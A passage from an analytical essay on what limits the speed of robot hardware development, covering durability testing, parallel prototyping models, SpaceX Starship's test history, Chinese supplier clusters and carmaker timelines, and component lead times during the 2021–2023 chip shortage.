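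Fleet data would also show the actual load on each joint. Harmonic Drive's formula cubes each torque before averaging, which gives extra weight to peaks. If a joint turns at a steady speed and spends 10 per cent of its time at twice its usual torque, the average of the cubes is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8, or 1.7 times what it would be without the peaks. Control software that avoided those peaks would make the bearing last 70 per cent longer without new hardware. But software that moved the robot more aggressively could shorten the life of a joint that had already passed its tests.

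### When the failure is new

These methods work best when engineers know how a part will fail. For a new kind of artificial muscle or touch-sensitive skin, they may not know which stress causes wear, what to measure, or how closely failure times cluster. To find an acceleration factor, they have to compare how long the part lasts under harsh and normal conditions. If it lasts years in normal use, the comparison could take years too, unless wear is predictable from early on.

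Familiar parts can fail in unexpected ways. Testing one of Agility's actuators on a stand, for example, would not have exposed the cable fault in the robot's leg. An AI that examined the design might have noticed the risk, but only by considering how the whole leg bent over thousands of steps. Once engineers know about such a fault, they can test a repair quickly. A machine that flexed the leg's circuit board once a second could reproduce 5,000 steps in less than an hour and a half.

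Finding a fault for the first time is therefore the slowest part, and how engineers look for the next fault affects how long testing takes. Suppose a robot has a cable that fails after 500 hours, a bearing that fails after 1,000 and a gear that fails after 2,000. If the team starts again with a new robot after each failure, it finds the gear fault only after 3,500 hours of running, or 146 days. If it replaces only the broken part and keeps the same robot running, it finds all three faults within 2,000 hours, or 83 days, and can design and test the new cable and bearing in the meantime. This works only if the repairs don't change the loads or temperatures elsewhere in the robot, and the redesigned gear still has to be tested from zero.

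## How much time parallel building saves

A team that builds several prototypes at once waits only once for the results. But it has to choose all the designs before seeing any results, so it may build ten robots with a fault that one would have revealed. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke modelled this trade-off in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (2001).

### How many to test in each round

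In the model, a designer has N candidate designs, and only one is right. A test costs c and shows for certain whether a candidate is right. The designer can test any number at once. Each round takes the same time, and that delay costs d. If none of the tested candidates is right, the designer rules them out and tests some of the others.

If all the candidates are equally likely to be right, the designer should plan for at most k rounds, where k is the whole-number part of

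1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/d).

The best number of test rounds rises with the cost of each test and falls with the cost of delay. If testing every candidate costs less than one round's delay, the designer should test them all at once.

Suppose ten engineers, each costing $2,500 a week, have 20 candidate designs and a 16-week prototype cycle. Each round's delay costs $400,000. If each design is a joint that costs $2,000 to build, all 20 cost only $40,000, so the team should build them all in one round. If each is a whole robot that costs $100,000, the formula gives three rounds.

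| Plan for 20 whole robots | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 16 weeks | $2.4 million |
| Rounds of 11, 7 and 2 | 25 weeks | $2.06 million |
| One at a time | 168 weeks | $5.25 million |

Building all 20 at once costs about $345,000 more than the cheapest plan and saves nearly nine weeks on average. Many companies would pay that much to save the time. Testing one at a time takes over three years.

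Shorter cycles make parallel building less worthwhile. With the 4.5-week cycle from the earlier example, the delay from each round costs $112,500 and the best plan has up to six rounds. Loch and colleagues give examples of shifts both towards parallel testing and away from it. Drug companies went from testing 5 or 10 compounds at a time to testing hundreds or thousands when tests became cheap. Car makers' simulations returned results almost immediately, which favours many quick rounds. AI that shortened robot cycles would also favour many quick rounds, unless it made each week of delay much more expensive.

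The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. Loch and colleagues conclude in the published version that unreliable tests make parallel testing less attractive, but they concluded the opposite in a 1999 draft.

They also show that engineers need fewer tests if they can test parts separately. They use the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who has to get every dial right at once faces 100¹⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500 tries on average. Similarly, a team choosing among five motors, five gearboxes and five controllers could test all 15 parts in one round, but would have to build 125 joints to test every combination. Separate tests miss faults that arise between parts, such as the cable that came loose when the leg of Agility's robot flexed.

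### One hundred prototypes or two rounds of ten

The model has only one right answer, so it can't be used to estimate how much a design improves when a team tries more variants. If the quality of variants instead follows a normal distribution and the team can tell which is best, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical variant, and the best of 100 is 2.51 better. Building ten times as many prototypes therefore increases the gain over a typical variant by less than two thirds.

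Suppose the team builds ten prototypes, picks the best, and builds ten variations on it that are as spread out as the first ten. If the gains add, the best of the second ten is about 3.1 standard deviations above the original average. The team would need nearly 600 prototypes to do as well in one cycle, compared with 20 over two cycles.

Building more variants in each round can still save time. The table shows how many rounds a team needs to match six rounds of ten variants each, with 16-week cycles.

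| Variants per round | Average gain per round | Rounds needed | Time | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 6 | 96 weeks | 60 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4 | 64 weeks | 400 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3 | 48 weeks | 3,000 |

Multiplying the prototypes in each round by 100 halves the time.

The gains from successive rounds don't always add. As a design approaches a physical limit, there is less left to improve. If the spread among the second ten variants is less than 63 per cent of the spread among the first ten, one round of 100 does better than two rounds of ten. Improvements can also conflict, as when a stronger finger motor makes the forearm overheat. Random changes to a good design mostly make it worse, so the second round's variants may be worse on average than the first round's winner.

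Under both plans, each round gains 29 per cent less if measurement errors are as large as the real differences between prototypes. A hundred variants from one team may also share a mistake, which would make them worth far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. But engineers who understand why a prototype failed don't have to change it at random, so their second round could gain much more than in the example. An AI that was good at diagnosing failures would strengthen the case for several rounds.

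### What SpaceX built and lost

SpaceX is the best-known user of hardware-rich development, which means building many test articles early and expecting to lose some. Its 124-metre Starship rocket has a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, and SpaceX intends to reuse both. By November 2026, SpaceX had built about three dozen upper stages and simpler test versions of them, and had flown 23.

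| Period | What flew | Flights | Time between flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to May 2021 | Upper stage alone, to about 10 km | 5 | 27 to 55 days |
| April 2023 to November 2024 | Full rocket, version 1 | 6 | 37 to 212 days |
| January to October 2025 | Full rocket, version 2 | 5 | 48 to 91 days |
| May to November 2026 | Full rocket, version 3 | 4 | 46 to 66 days |

Before these flights, SpaceX had made low hops with simpler vehicles and lost four prototypes in ground tests. In December 2020 the prototype SN8 crashed because low pressure in a fuel tank starved its engines. The next prototype, SN9, was already standing in its assembly building two days after the crash. It crashed in February when an engine failed during landing, so SpaceX began lighting all three engines for landings in case one did not start. SN10 landed too hard and exploded eight minutes later, and SN11 broke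 up after relighting an engine. SpaceX then skipped three vehicles in the series and flew SN15, which had new electronics, propellant systems and engines. It landed intact in May 2021, five months after SN8 crashed.

Building ahead kept the gaps between these flights to a month or two. But SpaceX still found the faults one after another, because a rocket that fails early provides no data on the later parts of its flight. The full rocket's boosters are the clearest example. On Flight 1, in April 2023, the rocket spun out of control before its stages separated. The second booster survived separation but failed on the way back, and the third was lost about 400 metres above the sea. The fourth splashed down under control, and in October 2024 the launch tower caught the fifth. If SpaceX had launched ten copies of the first rocket on the same day, it would have learned a lot about the first fault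 but very little about landing.

New versions of Starship brought new faults. SpaceX lost the first three upper stages of version 2 after leaks or engine failures, and a fourth in a ground test, which delayed the next flight by about two months. Version 2 first flew successfully seven months after its debut. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026) reports that SpaceX redesigned the upper stage's propulsion for version 3 to address the fires and introduced a new engine, the Raptor 3. Version 3 first flew 221 days after the last flight of version 2, the longest gap between flights of the full rocket. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines shut down during the climb and others failed during the attempted return. That booster and the next one both hit the water at high speed. The third made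 a controlled splashdown in September 2026, four months after version 3's first flight.

SpaceX has built far more engines than rockets. It built its 100th Raptor in July 2021 (Ali, 2021, *SpaceX celebrates the build of its 100th Starship Raptor engine*) and later reached nearly 400 (Wccftech, *SpaceX Has Built Nearly 400 Starship Raptor Rocket Engines*). The full rocket's 15 flights alone used more than 500 different engines, since each new booster needs 33 and each upper stage needs six. SpaceX also tests engines much more often than it flies them, with 24 firings in one week of August 2025 (Alcantarilla Romera, 2025, *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor*).

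The Raptor 3 has about 35 per cent more thrust than the first Raptor and weighs 27 per cent less. But nearly seven years passed between the two engines' first flights, and Raptor 3s still failed on their first flight despite months of ground firings. Test stands let SpaceX run many engines cheaply, but they evidently did not reproduce everything that happens when 33 engines restart on a falling booster.

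### What SpaceX expected

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| June 2019: build an engine every 12 hours by the end of the year | One a day for a week, reported in October 2022 |
| November 2024: up to 25 flights in 2025 | Five |
| November 2024: catch an upper stage within about six months | Caught in November 2026, after two years |
| June 2026: carry payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026 | 26 satellites in September 2026 |

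The engine figures come from Teslarati. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* (2026) notes that SpaceX missed its 2025 target by a factor of five. It also reports that American regulators had allowed up to 25 launches a year from May, so permission was not the only limit. SpaceX had set the target it did meet just a few months earlier, in the prospectus for its share sale (SpaceX, 2026), which also reports that it spent $3 billion on Starship's development in 2025. Dinner's *SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026) reports that the company called off its first attempt to catch a version 3 booster. SpaceX first caught a booster in 2024 but had yet to catch one of the new design.

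SpaceX's forecasts were therefore too optimistic by a factor of about four or five in several cases, even though it knew its suppliers, budget and production plans better than anyone. That is a reason to discount forecasts that assume parallel building will remove most delays. The missed forecasts don't show that SpaceX was slow, because nobody else has built a comparable rocket.

### Whether SpaceX is five times faster than Blue Origin

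Kokotajlo's robot forecast relied partly on the impression that SpaceX moves about five times faster than Blue Origin, another rocket company. That ratio depends heavily on which milestone is used to compare them.

| Milestone | SpaceX | Blue Origin | SpaceX faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding to first orbit | 6 years (2002 to 2008) | 24 years (2000 to 2025) | 4 times |
| Founding to first landing of an orbital rocket's booster | 13 years (2002 to 2015) | 25 years (2000 to 2025) | About 2 times |
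| First orbit to that landing | 7 years | 10 months | Blue Origin was faster |
| Newest large rocket to orbit | About 8 years (2018 to 2026) | About 8 years (2016 to 2025) | No difference |
| Next flight after damage to the launch pad | 7 months (2023) | 7 to 8 months (planned) | Little difference |

The first comparison is the closest to Kokotajlo's figure, but the companies had different goals. SpaceX began with a small orbital rocket, whereas Blue Origin spent many years on a rocket for short tourist flights to the edge of space. Blue Origin reached orbit with a much larger rocket, New Glenn, after it had already landed suborbital boosters. It could also learn from SpaceX, which helps explain why it needed only ten months to land an orbital booster.

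For the newest rockets, the table counts from when SpaceX began building the first Starship test vehicle and from when Blue Origin announced New Glenn. Starship is larger, and SpaceX intends to reuse both stages, so reaching orbit in the same time may still mean that SpaceX did more work per year. SpaceX also had a lot of money. The Space Review estimates that it has invested $15 billion in Starship in total, and The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion* reports that annual research spending in SpaceX's space business rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025.

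The pad accidents are an imperfect comparison too. Starship's first launch badly damaged its pad, and SpaceX added a water system before the next flight. On 28 May 2026, an explosion during an engine test destroyed a New Glenn rocket and damaged Blue Origin's only New Glenn launch pad, according to Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026). The company is redesigning the pad to change how it assembles the rocket there (Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026)). It first hoped to fly again by the end of the year, but slow repairs have caused a further delay, according to Washenko's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026). The new target is January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026)). Spare pads, like spare rockets,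 prevent one accident from stopping all tests, and SpaceX has since built a second Starship pad, which it used in 2026 while rebuilding the first.

Kokotajlo's fivefold figure is much too low for output. SpaceX had launched about 650 rockets to orbit by March 2026, while Blue Origin had launched only a few. The figure is too high for most of the development milestones, where SpaceX was between one and four times as fast. These lower ratios are more relevant here because the question is how soon a new design works.

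### What carries over to robots

Robots are much cheaper to lose than rockets. At the 2025 rate, Starship's development cost about $58 million a week, so a spare rocket costing roughly $100 million is worth building if it saves two weeks. The break-even time is probably longer, because some of that spending is on the rockets themselves. A robot company could build a thousand $100,000 prototypes for the price of one rocket. It can also test them every day, and its engineers can usually examine a broken robot the same afternoon. SpaceX has often had to work out what happened from measurements and video, because the vehicle had sunk or broken apart.

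Robots are at a disadvantage in durability testing because a joint may need thousands of hours to wear out, whereas a Starship test flight can reveal a serious fault in minutes.

Both kinds of project have to wait for parts, and the wait is longer when the parts differ. Making a hundred different gears takes a hundred machine set-ups instead of the one needed for identical gears. That would take 62 to 100 hours at the set-up times in the machine-shop survey. Teams can reduce set-up time by varying the parts they can print, such as housings and finger pads, and using the same design across robots for parts that take longer to get.

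Optimists can reasonably cite SpaceX as evidence that companies partly choose how fast they develop hardware. The median gap between flights of the full Starship is 74 days, or under 11 weeks, shorter than the 16-week cycle assumed here for a robot. Most robot companies could afford to build more spare prototypes than they do, and an AI could manage many more designs at once than a human team could.

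A sceptic can reply that the gaps between major versions were long even with this much money and hardware. Ars Technica's *Once again, SpaceX has set a new record for the tallest rocket* (2026) counts three versions in three years. The second flew 21 months after the first, and the third 16 months after the second, close to the 18-month median for recent humanoid and legged robots. SpaceX had also usually built much of the next rocket before it saw the results of the last one, so the 74-day gap isn't a full prototype cycle. Correcting a serious fault, such as the version 3 booster's failed landings, took several months.

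I find the sceptic's reply stronger on the number of rounds than on their length.

SpaceX had to find its faults one after another, but it spent much of the time between them on design, repairs and building, which a capable AI might speed up.

Robot makers can also use parallel building to avoid waiting for parts after a test. Suppose a team expects a gear to be too weak and orders three stronger versions before testing the first. If one of them solves the problem, the team skips the four weeks of design and eight weeks of waiting in the next 16-week cycle. If this works 60 per cent of the time, cycles after the first average 8.8 weeks, and six cycles, including the first, take 60 weeks instead of 96. The saving depends on correctly guessing which part will fail, so stronger gears would not have helped Agility's engineers when the problem was a loose cable.

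## Whether nearby suppliers speed up development

Engineers can get a part sooner if its maker is nearby. Some writers think this makes hardware companies in Shenzhen several times faster than American or European ones. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* claims that the drone maker DJI could get any part from a Shenzhen factory within hours, while its American competitor GoPro spent several weeks on each version of its drone. But SemiAnalysis only guesses at why GoPro took so long, and does not compare how long each company waited for the same part.

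### What a nearby supplier changes

Shenzhen's "Robot Valley" runs for about 10 kilometres along one road. In *How long does it take to build a robot in China?*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Li (2026) reports that the area has over 200 robotics companies, including more than 25 that make complete humanoids. An engineer at one of them, EngineAI, told Li that he revises a robot's control software in the morning, drives 25 minutes to the factory to test it, and returns in the afternoon to improve it. This fast cycle is for software, however, and a company could avoid the drive by keeping a robot near its programmers.

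An engineer with a nearby hardware supplier can collect a finished part the same day, or visit the workshop to settle a question that might take several emails. A local shop may also have a spare motor in stock, whereas Selvaraj and Kuosmanen's start-up could wait two weeks for one.

Some suppliers in these regions also accept very small orders. 翁 (2026), in *科技观察｜人形机器人奔向“量产元年”，硬件研发的卡点如何被填上*, writes that traditional suppliers have little interest in such orders, but that the Shenzhen parts maker JLC will make one or two copies of a part. Spare capacity may help too. A Reuters investigation, carried in Mwanaspoti's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, reports that China's car factories could build 54 million cars a year but built 27.5 million. If workshops that make robot parts were also about half busy, the earlier queueing formula implies that orders would not wait long,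 but nobody quoted in the investigation measured how busy those workshops are.

Robot makers can also use parts and skills from other industries. A manufacturing manager at the Shanghai company AgiBot told Lin-gang Special Area, a local government site, that electric-car motors and gearboxes helped the company quickly produce humanoids at scale. The Next Web's *The factory that built your iPhone is now building the robot* (2026) describes a humanoid from the phone maker Honor that won a 21-kilometre race. The robot used cooling technology from Honor's phones and structural parts from two phone suppliers. By mid-2025, dozens of Chinese companies were selling ready-made humanoid joints, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators*.

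Nearby suppliers may not be able to make the right part. Longport's *Agibot Pulls Ahead of Musk This Time* reports that AgiBot found no supplier of joints, reducers, hands or batteries that could deliver reliably for thousands of robots. The company developed new parts and processes with its suppliers and required the main ones to be able to respond within half an hour.

### Reported turnaround times

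翁 gives the most specific times for Chinese robot parts, but JLC supplied the examples and has an interest in choosing the fastest.

| Project | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Sample parts for a robot-hand company | 1 day at best |
| A set of custom parts for a robot hand | 3 days |
| LimX Dynamics: design, make and test a revised control module | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Youibot: humanoid from design to industrial work | 25 days |
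| RoboParty: two-legged robot from concept to steady running | About 120 days |

The times for individual parts are not clearly shorter than those the American company Protolabs offers for simple machined parts. RoboParty took four months and the London start-up Humanoid took seven, but that is less than twice as fast, and the robots are different. A robot could run for at most 600 hours in Youibot's 25 days, so the company cannot have tested the whole machine for long before putting it to work.

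American start-ups seem to find some parts easier to get in Shenzhen. The Information's *Why U.S. Robotics Startups Are Stuffing Parts From China in Luggage* describes a San Francisco investor who bought robot parts for friends' companies at the city's electronics market and flew home with them in a suitcase. This suggests having parts in stock matters more than being nearby, since a flight takes less than a day.

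### EngineAI, UBTech and Unitree

Zhao Tongyang founded EngineAI in Shenzhen in 2023, and the company launched its first two-legged robot in July 2024, 7 to 19 months later. Figure took 10 to 22 months from its founding to its first working robot, so the two may have been equally fast. EngineAI also had a head start. Zhao had led the humanoid programme at the car maker XPeng, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’*. Most of the core team came from XPeng's robotics unit, according to the encyclopedia entry *Engine AI*.

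UBTech, also in Shenzhen, took nine months to go from its Walker S1 humanoid to the Walker S2, its head of research said in an article by Zhang (August 2025). Another UBTech executive told Li that Robot Valley "leads the world" in rapid prototyping. But UBTech had years of earlier work to draw on, having spent 2012 to 2022 developing core technologies, according to a company announcement, AAP's *UBTECH Launches UWORLD U1, the World's First Full-Size Mass-Produced Ultra-Bionic Humanoid Robot* (2026). And 1X, in California, has taken slightly less time between versions of its humanoid.

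Unitree is in Hangzhou, in a different manufacturing region, the Yangtze River Delta. It launched its first commercial robot about a year after its founding, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, had already been building robots for years. In remarks published by Geopolitechs, he said he had made a small two-legged robot for about 200 yuan in 2009 and then firmly opposed developing humanoids for years. Unitree makes most of its own parts, so it is better evidence that making parts in-house speeds up development than that buying from nearby suppliers does.

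### How Chinese carmakers cut development time

Better comparisons exist for cars. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that China's new electric-car makers take about 24 months from concept to launch, compared with 40 to 50 or more at other companies. The consultancy Bain, cited by SpaceDaily, gives 24 to 30 months for younger brands and 48 to 54 for established ones. Bain also found that the most innovative Chinese companies spend less than a third as much on developing a car. Reuters reports development times as short as 18 months. By these figures, Chinese companies are roughly two or three times as fast.

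McKinsey also estimates how much time each change saves, using company announcements, outside data and interviews.

| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More simulation and automated testing | 9 to 11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3 to 10 |
| Making more parts in-house and involving suppliers earlier | 3 to 4 |
| Starting tooling earlier and using cheap temporary moulds | 1 to 4 |
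| Fewer models and more shared parts | 1 to 3 |
| Faster decisions and closer project management | 1 to 3 |

Using the midpoint of each range, the changes save a total of 26.5 months. Supplier changes account for 3.5 of those months, or about 13 per cent, and adding all the tooling savings raises the share to 23 per cent. Little of this saving has to depend on how close suppliers are, since a company anywhere can make parts in-house or order moulds early. Suppliers may matter more for robots, because parts take up half of the 16-week prototype cycle in the earlier example, while a car project includes a lot of testing and certification.

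Location also does not explain differences in development speed within China. McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* finds that China's new electric-car makers are up to twice as fast as other carmakers there, which can buy from many of the same suppliers. But some of the slower companies may do much of their design work abroad.

Working closely with suppliers seems to matter more for development speed than being near them. Dyer (1996), in *Specialized Supplier Networks as a Source of Competitive Advantage*, studied carmakers and their suppliers and found that companies developed new models faster when their people had more specialised knowledge of working together. Nearby factories were associated with lower inventory costs instead. These findings are only correlations, and working near each other may make it easier to build that knowledge.

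A case in the Reuters investigation fits Dyer's finding. In October 2023 the carmaker Chery called engineers and suppliers to a test track, where they spent a weekend planning new steering and suspension for a car Chery was about to sell in Europe. The company began shipping the revised cars six weeks later. The engineer in charge, who had worked for an Italian carmaker, thought Western companies would have needed well over a year. Since the suppliers had to travel to the meeting, a company elsewhere could have done the same.

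The best evidence that nearby suppliers speed up development is a comparison within one company, the German parts maker Bosch. TTNews' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* reports that Bosch engineers near Shanghai redesigned an electrical connector in six months, about half the time their colleagues in Germany would have needed. An electric-car maker in that region can often find every component within 200 miles. But the time comparison comes from unnamed people, and differences in the two teams' hours and testing rules may also have contributed to the gap.

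### Longer hours, less testing and other explanations

Chery's chief engineer for international brands told Reuters that employees of Chinese carmakers often work six 12-hour days a week. That 72-hour week is 1.8 times as long as a 40-hour one. If development time depended only on hours worked, a 24-month project would take 43 months at 40 hours a week. Long hours would then explain nearly the whole gap, but they probably explain much less, because tired engineers get less done per hour and a durability test doesn't finish sooner when people work late. Distance speeds up development at Zeekr, another Chinese carmaker, which gets up to 20 hours of development a day by passing work between engineers in China and Sweden.

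Chinese carmakers also test less before launch. They do 65 per cent of their testing with software, compared with 40 to 50 per cent elsewhere, according to McKinsey. John Paul MacDuffie, who researches Chinese production methods, told Bloomberg that much of the speed comes from overlapping stages and starting production before validation is complete. Toyota typically builds six prototype versions of a model and drives them for tens of thousands of miles. Toyota employees were impressed by the speed of the Chinese carmaker BYD but worried about how long BYD's cars would last.

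That worry has some basis. A J.D. Power survey found that the dependability of cars sold in China had declined for a second year, and that the best Japanese and American joint ventures were ahead of local brands. Chinese cars consistently earn top European crash-test ratings, but those tests don't measure how long a car lasts. Robot makers may be accepting similar limits. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that UBTech described its Walker S2 as at most half as efficient as a human worker.

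Subsidies can shorten prototyping cycles indirectly, by paying for more engineers and for suppliers' spare machines. Rhodium Group calculates that subsidies equalled 35 per cent of BYD's net income in 2025. GPS Daily's *Shenzhen district powers dense robot innovation ecosystem* attributes the success of the district around Robot Valley more to closeness than to subsidies, but it also describes funds there that aim to invest about 50 billion yuan in young technology companies.

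Reuters reports that Chinese carmakers often imitated foreign models until about a decade ago. Copying could explain how Chinese companies caught up, but not how they became faster than the companies they copied. Some robot makers also start with simpler machines. EngineAI's first robot sold for 38,500 yuan, a little over $5,000. A company can sell a cheap walking robot without solving the hand problems that have delayed Tesla.

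### Reproducing the advantage elsewhere

Japanese carmakers once had a similar lead, of about 12 months according to *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development* (Clark and Fujimoto, 1989). *Project Scope and Project Performance* (Clark, 1989) attributed a significant part of it to designing more new parts and involving suppliers heavily in the engineering. By 1995, American and European companies had made significant progress in catching up, according to *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* (1995). They did so without moving to Japan, by overlapping stages and changing how they used suppliers and managed projects.

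American robot makers are trying to catch up by making more parts themselves. Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence* reports that 1X makes motors, batteries, transmissions and sensors at its Californian factory. Figure makes its own actuators, hands and batteries but buys some individual parts. Making parts in-house can shorten waits, as it has at Unitree, but the company has to pay for machines whose cost a supplier would spread across many customers.

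Robotics companies outside China will still depend on it for some materials. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* estimates that China has 90 per cent of the capacity to make the permanent magnets used in motors, compared with 40 per cent for precision bearings and 30 per cent for driver boards. A company can stock enough magnets for a few hundred prototypes, so this dependence is a bigger problem for mass production than for development.

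Some companies prefer to move closer to suppliers. Toyota is building a Lexus factory near Shanghai, and Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *China speed reshapes global vehicle manufacturing* reports that Toyota cited the area's mature supply chain, logistics and workforce. Toyota expects to develop cars there much faster than in Japan, although its employees have doubts about BYD's methods.

### How much of a cycle distance explains

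As an illustration, suppose an overseas supplier takes five working days to deliver a part, including customs, and a local one delivers it the same day. In a 16-week cycle of 80 working days, the local supplier saves about 6 per cent. If the overseas supplier also raises three questions that each add a day, and one faulty part takes another five days to replace, the cycle grows to 88 days and the local supplier saves 13 of them, or 15 per cent.

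Distance therefore probably accounts for 5 to 15 per cent of a typical cycle, far too little to make a company several times faster. Getting priority from suppliers matters more. For the robot elbow in the earlier example, expediting all three parts saved 15 to 23 working days, three to five times as much as avoiding a five-day delivery. Engineers in Shenzhen may get priority more easily because many suppliers there compete for small orders, but companies elsewhere can pay for it.

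AI could narrow the gap in some ways. It can work around the clock without a second office in Sweden and answer a supplier's questions while engineers sleep. Zeekr already uses AI to search 20 years of designs for existing parts that would suit a new car, and a company anywhere could do the same with its own designs or a supplier's catalogue.

But the faster everything else becomes, the more delivery time matters.

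| Cycle | Overseas supplier | Local supplier | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's example | 80 days | 75 days | 6% |
| Instant design and expedited parts | 30.5 days | 25.5 days | 16% |

The second row uses the earlier 5.5-week cycle, adjusted for the different delivery times. If AI also halved the three weeks of testing, using the local supplier would shorten the cycle by 22 per cent. A company far from its suppliers could avoid some of these waits by keeping spare parts and ordering likely replacements before a test.

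## Whether component lead times are physical limits or a response to demand

In 2022, some buyers waited more than a year for a microcontroller, a small chip of the kind that runs a robot's joints and sensors. Before the pandemic, the average chip took 10 to 15 weeks to arrive. Chipmakers had not switched to a slower process, so orders spent nearly all of the extra time in a queue.

The shortages of 2021 to 2023 are a natural experiment for testing whether a part's lead time is mostly production or mostly waiting. If it is mostly waiting, it should rise with demand and fall again afterwards, whereas a lead time that is mostly production should hardly change even when orders double.

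### Lead times during the shortages

Two series cover all kinds of chips. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023) gives averages from Susquehanna Financial Group, and Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* (2023) uses data from LevaData. The longest lead times are for microcontrollers, reported by Electronic Design, and for power chips from the supplier onsemi, reported by Jabil, a contract manufacturer. TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times* shows how far lead times for car chips had recovered by the end of 2023.

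For strain wave gears, the best evidence is the order backlog of the largest maker, Harmonic Drive Systems, in its annual reports for the years to March 2022 and March 2023. Dividing the backlog by the year's average monthly sales gives the number of months the company would have needed to clear its orders at that year's pace.

| Part | Before | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chip (Susquehanna) | 10 to 15 weeks | 27 weeks, May 2022 | 24 weeks, December 2022 |
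| Average chip (LevaData) | About 10 weeks | 36 weeks, January 2022 | 27 weeks, January 2023 |
| Microcontrollers | – | Up to 60 weeks, 2022 | Almost 22 weeks for car controllers and processors, late 2023 |
| Power chips | – | 50 weeks at onsemi | 16 to 17 weeks for cars, late 2023 |
| Strain wave gears and actuators (backlog) | 4.3 months, March 2021 | 10.6 months, March 2022 | 5.3 months, March 2023 |

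The two chip series differ in the level and date of their peaks, but lead times at least doubled in both. If chipmakers could deliver in 15 weeks or less before the pandemic, at least 12 weeks of the 27-week lead time in May 2022 were avoidable in principle. For a microcontroller that took 60 weeks, probably three quarters or more of the wait was avoidable.

A servo drive, which regulates the power to a motor, needs both microcontrollers and power chips. So does a programmable controller, which coordinates the machines in a factory. A manufacturer with every other part in stock could not finish either product until the last chip arrived. Some customers of Harmonic Drive Systems needed fewer of its gears because they had run out of chips and cut production.

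The backlog is only a rough guide to lead times because it includes orders that customers wanted delivered much later. By March 2025 it had fallen to about 4.2 months, almost exactly its level before the boom, based on sales in the company's 2025 annual report and order figures from Envalith.

### Ordering early makes the queue longer

Customers made the shortage look worse than it was. Suppose a robot maker uses 1,000 gears a month and the lead time rises from four months to ten. To avoid running out, it has to place orders for the next ten months instead of the next four, so it orders 6,000 extra gears without building a single extra robot. In general, a customer that uses q parts a month adds

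q × (L₂ − L₁)

to the supplier's queue when the lead time rises from L₁ to L₂ months. This lengthens the lead time further, which leads customers to order even earlier. When the lead time falls back to four months, the robot maker can stop ordering for six months. A customer can also order the same part from two suppliers and cancel whichever order is slower.

Harmonic Drive Systems' orders followed this pattern. In the year to March 2022, orders rose 128 per cent while sales rose 54 per cent. The next year, sales rose another 25 per cent but orders fell 41 per cent, partly, the company said, because customers had ordered ahead. Customers cancelled 2 billion yen of orders in the first year and 4.3 billion in the second.

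Quoted lead times can also stay high after actual lead times have fallen. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) reports that distributors hesitated to quote shorter times because they feared customers would cancel. Actual lead times therefore probably fell somewhat faster than the published figures.

### How long it takes to add capacity

A queue for components can disappear because customers order less or because suppliers make more. If AI makes robots much more useful, customers are unlikely to order less, so how quickly suppliers can expand matters most.

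Gear makers can expand quite quickly if they already have a building. Harmonic Drive's *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) announced that the company would raise its Japanese output from 150,000 to 220,000 strain wave gears a month by August 2022. The company planned to spend 6.5 billion yen, about $70 million, on equipment for a plant it had finished in 2019. Its annual report shows that it installed the last of that year's machines in March 2023 and increased capacity by 38 per cent, instead of the planned 47. The expansion took about 17 months from the announcement, seven more than planned.

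The regional figures show the benefit. In Japan, the backlog for gears fell from 11 months of sales to 2 within a year. The American subsidiary added no capacity that year, and its gear backlog still equalled 12 months of sales. The sharper fall in demand in Japan also explains much of this difference, since gear orders fell by 65 per cent there and only 12 per cent in North America.

New chip factories take years to build. According to Jabil, Texas Instruments planned to start building a second factory in Lehi, Utah, in the second half of 2023 and to begin production there in 2026 at the earliest. Lead times for most car chips were back to normal by the end of 2023, so that factory cannot have ended the shortage. Falling demand for consumer electronics and expansion at existing plants must have been the main reasons lead times fell.

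The recovery only partly supports an optimistic view. Most of the extra lead time was a response to demand, but customers waited one to two years for lead times to return to normal, and the delays might have lasted longer if demand had kept growing.

### Why gear makers don't build ahead of demand

Gear makers could keep enough spare capacity to avoid these queues, but they have lost money by expanding too early. During an earlier shortage in 2017, The Robot Report wrote that Harmonic Drive had lengthened its delivery times and planned to raise production from 95,000 gears a month to 400,000 by 2020, with new plants in Japan and the United States. Its sales then fell 45 per cent in one year, and it made a loss. In late 2021 its Japanese plants could still make only 150,000 a month.

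Much the same happened after the 2022 boom. Sales fell by 22 per cent in the year to March 2024, and profit before tax and exceptional items fell from 10.8 billion yen to 0.6 billion. The company's list of business risks includes the possibility that it may not recover its spending on capacity if demand is lower than expected.

McKinsey finds the same reluctance among makers of humanoid parts. Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while orders are small, and without those lines robots stay expensive. McKinsey expects suppliers to invest on a large scale once they can rely on several years of orders, stable designs and standard ways of connecting parts.

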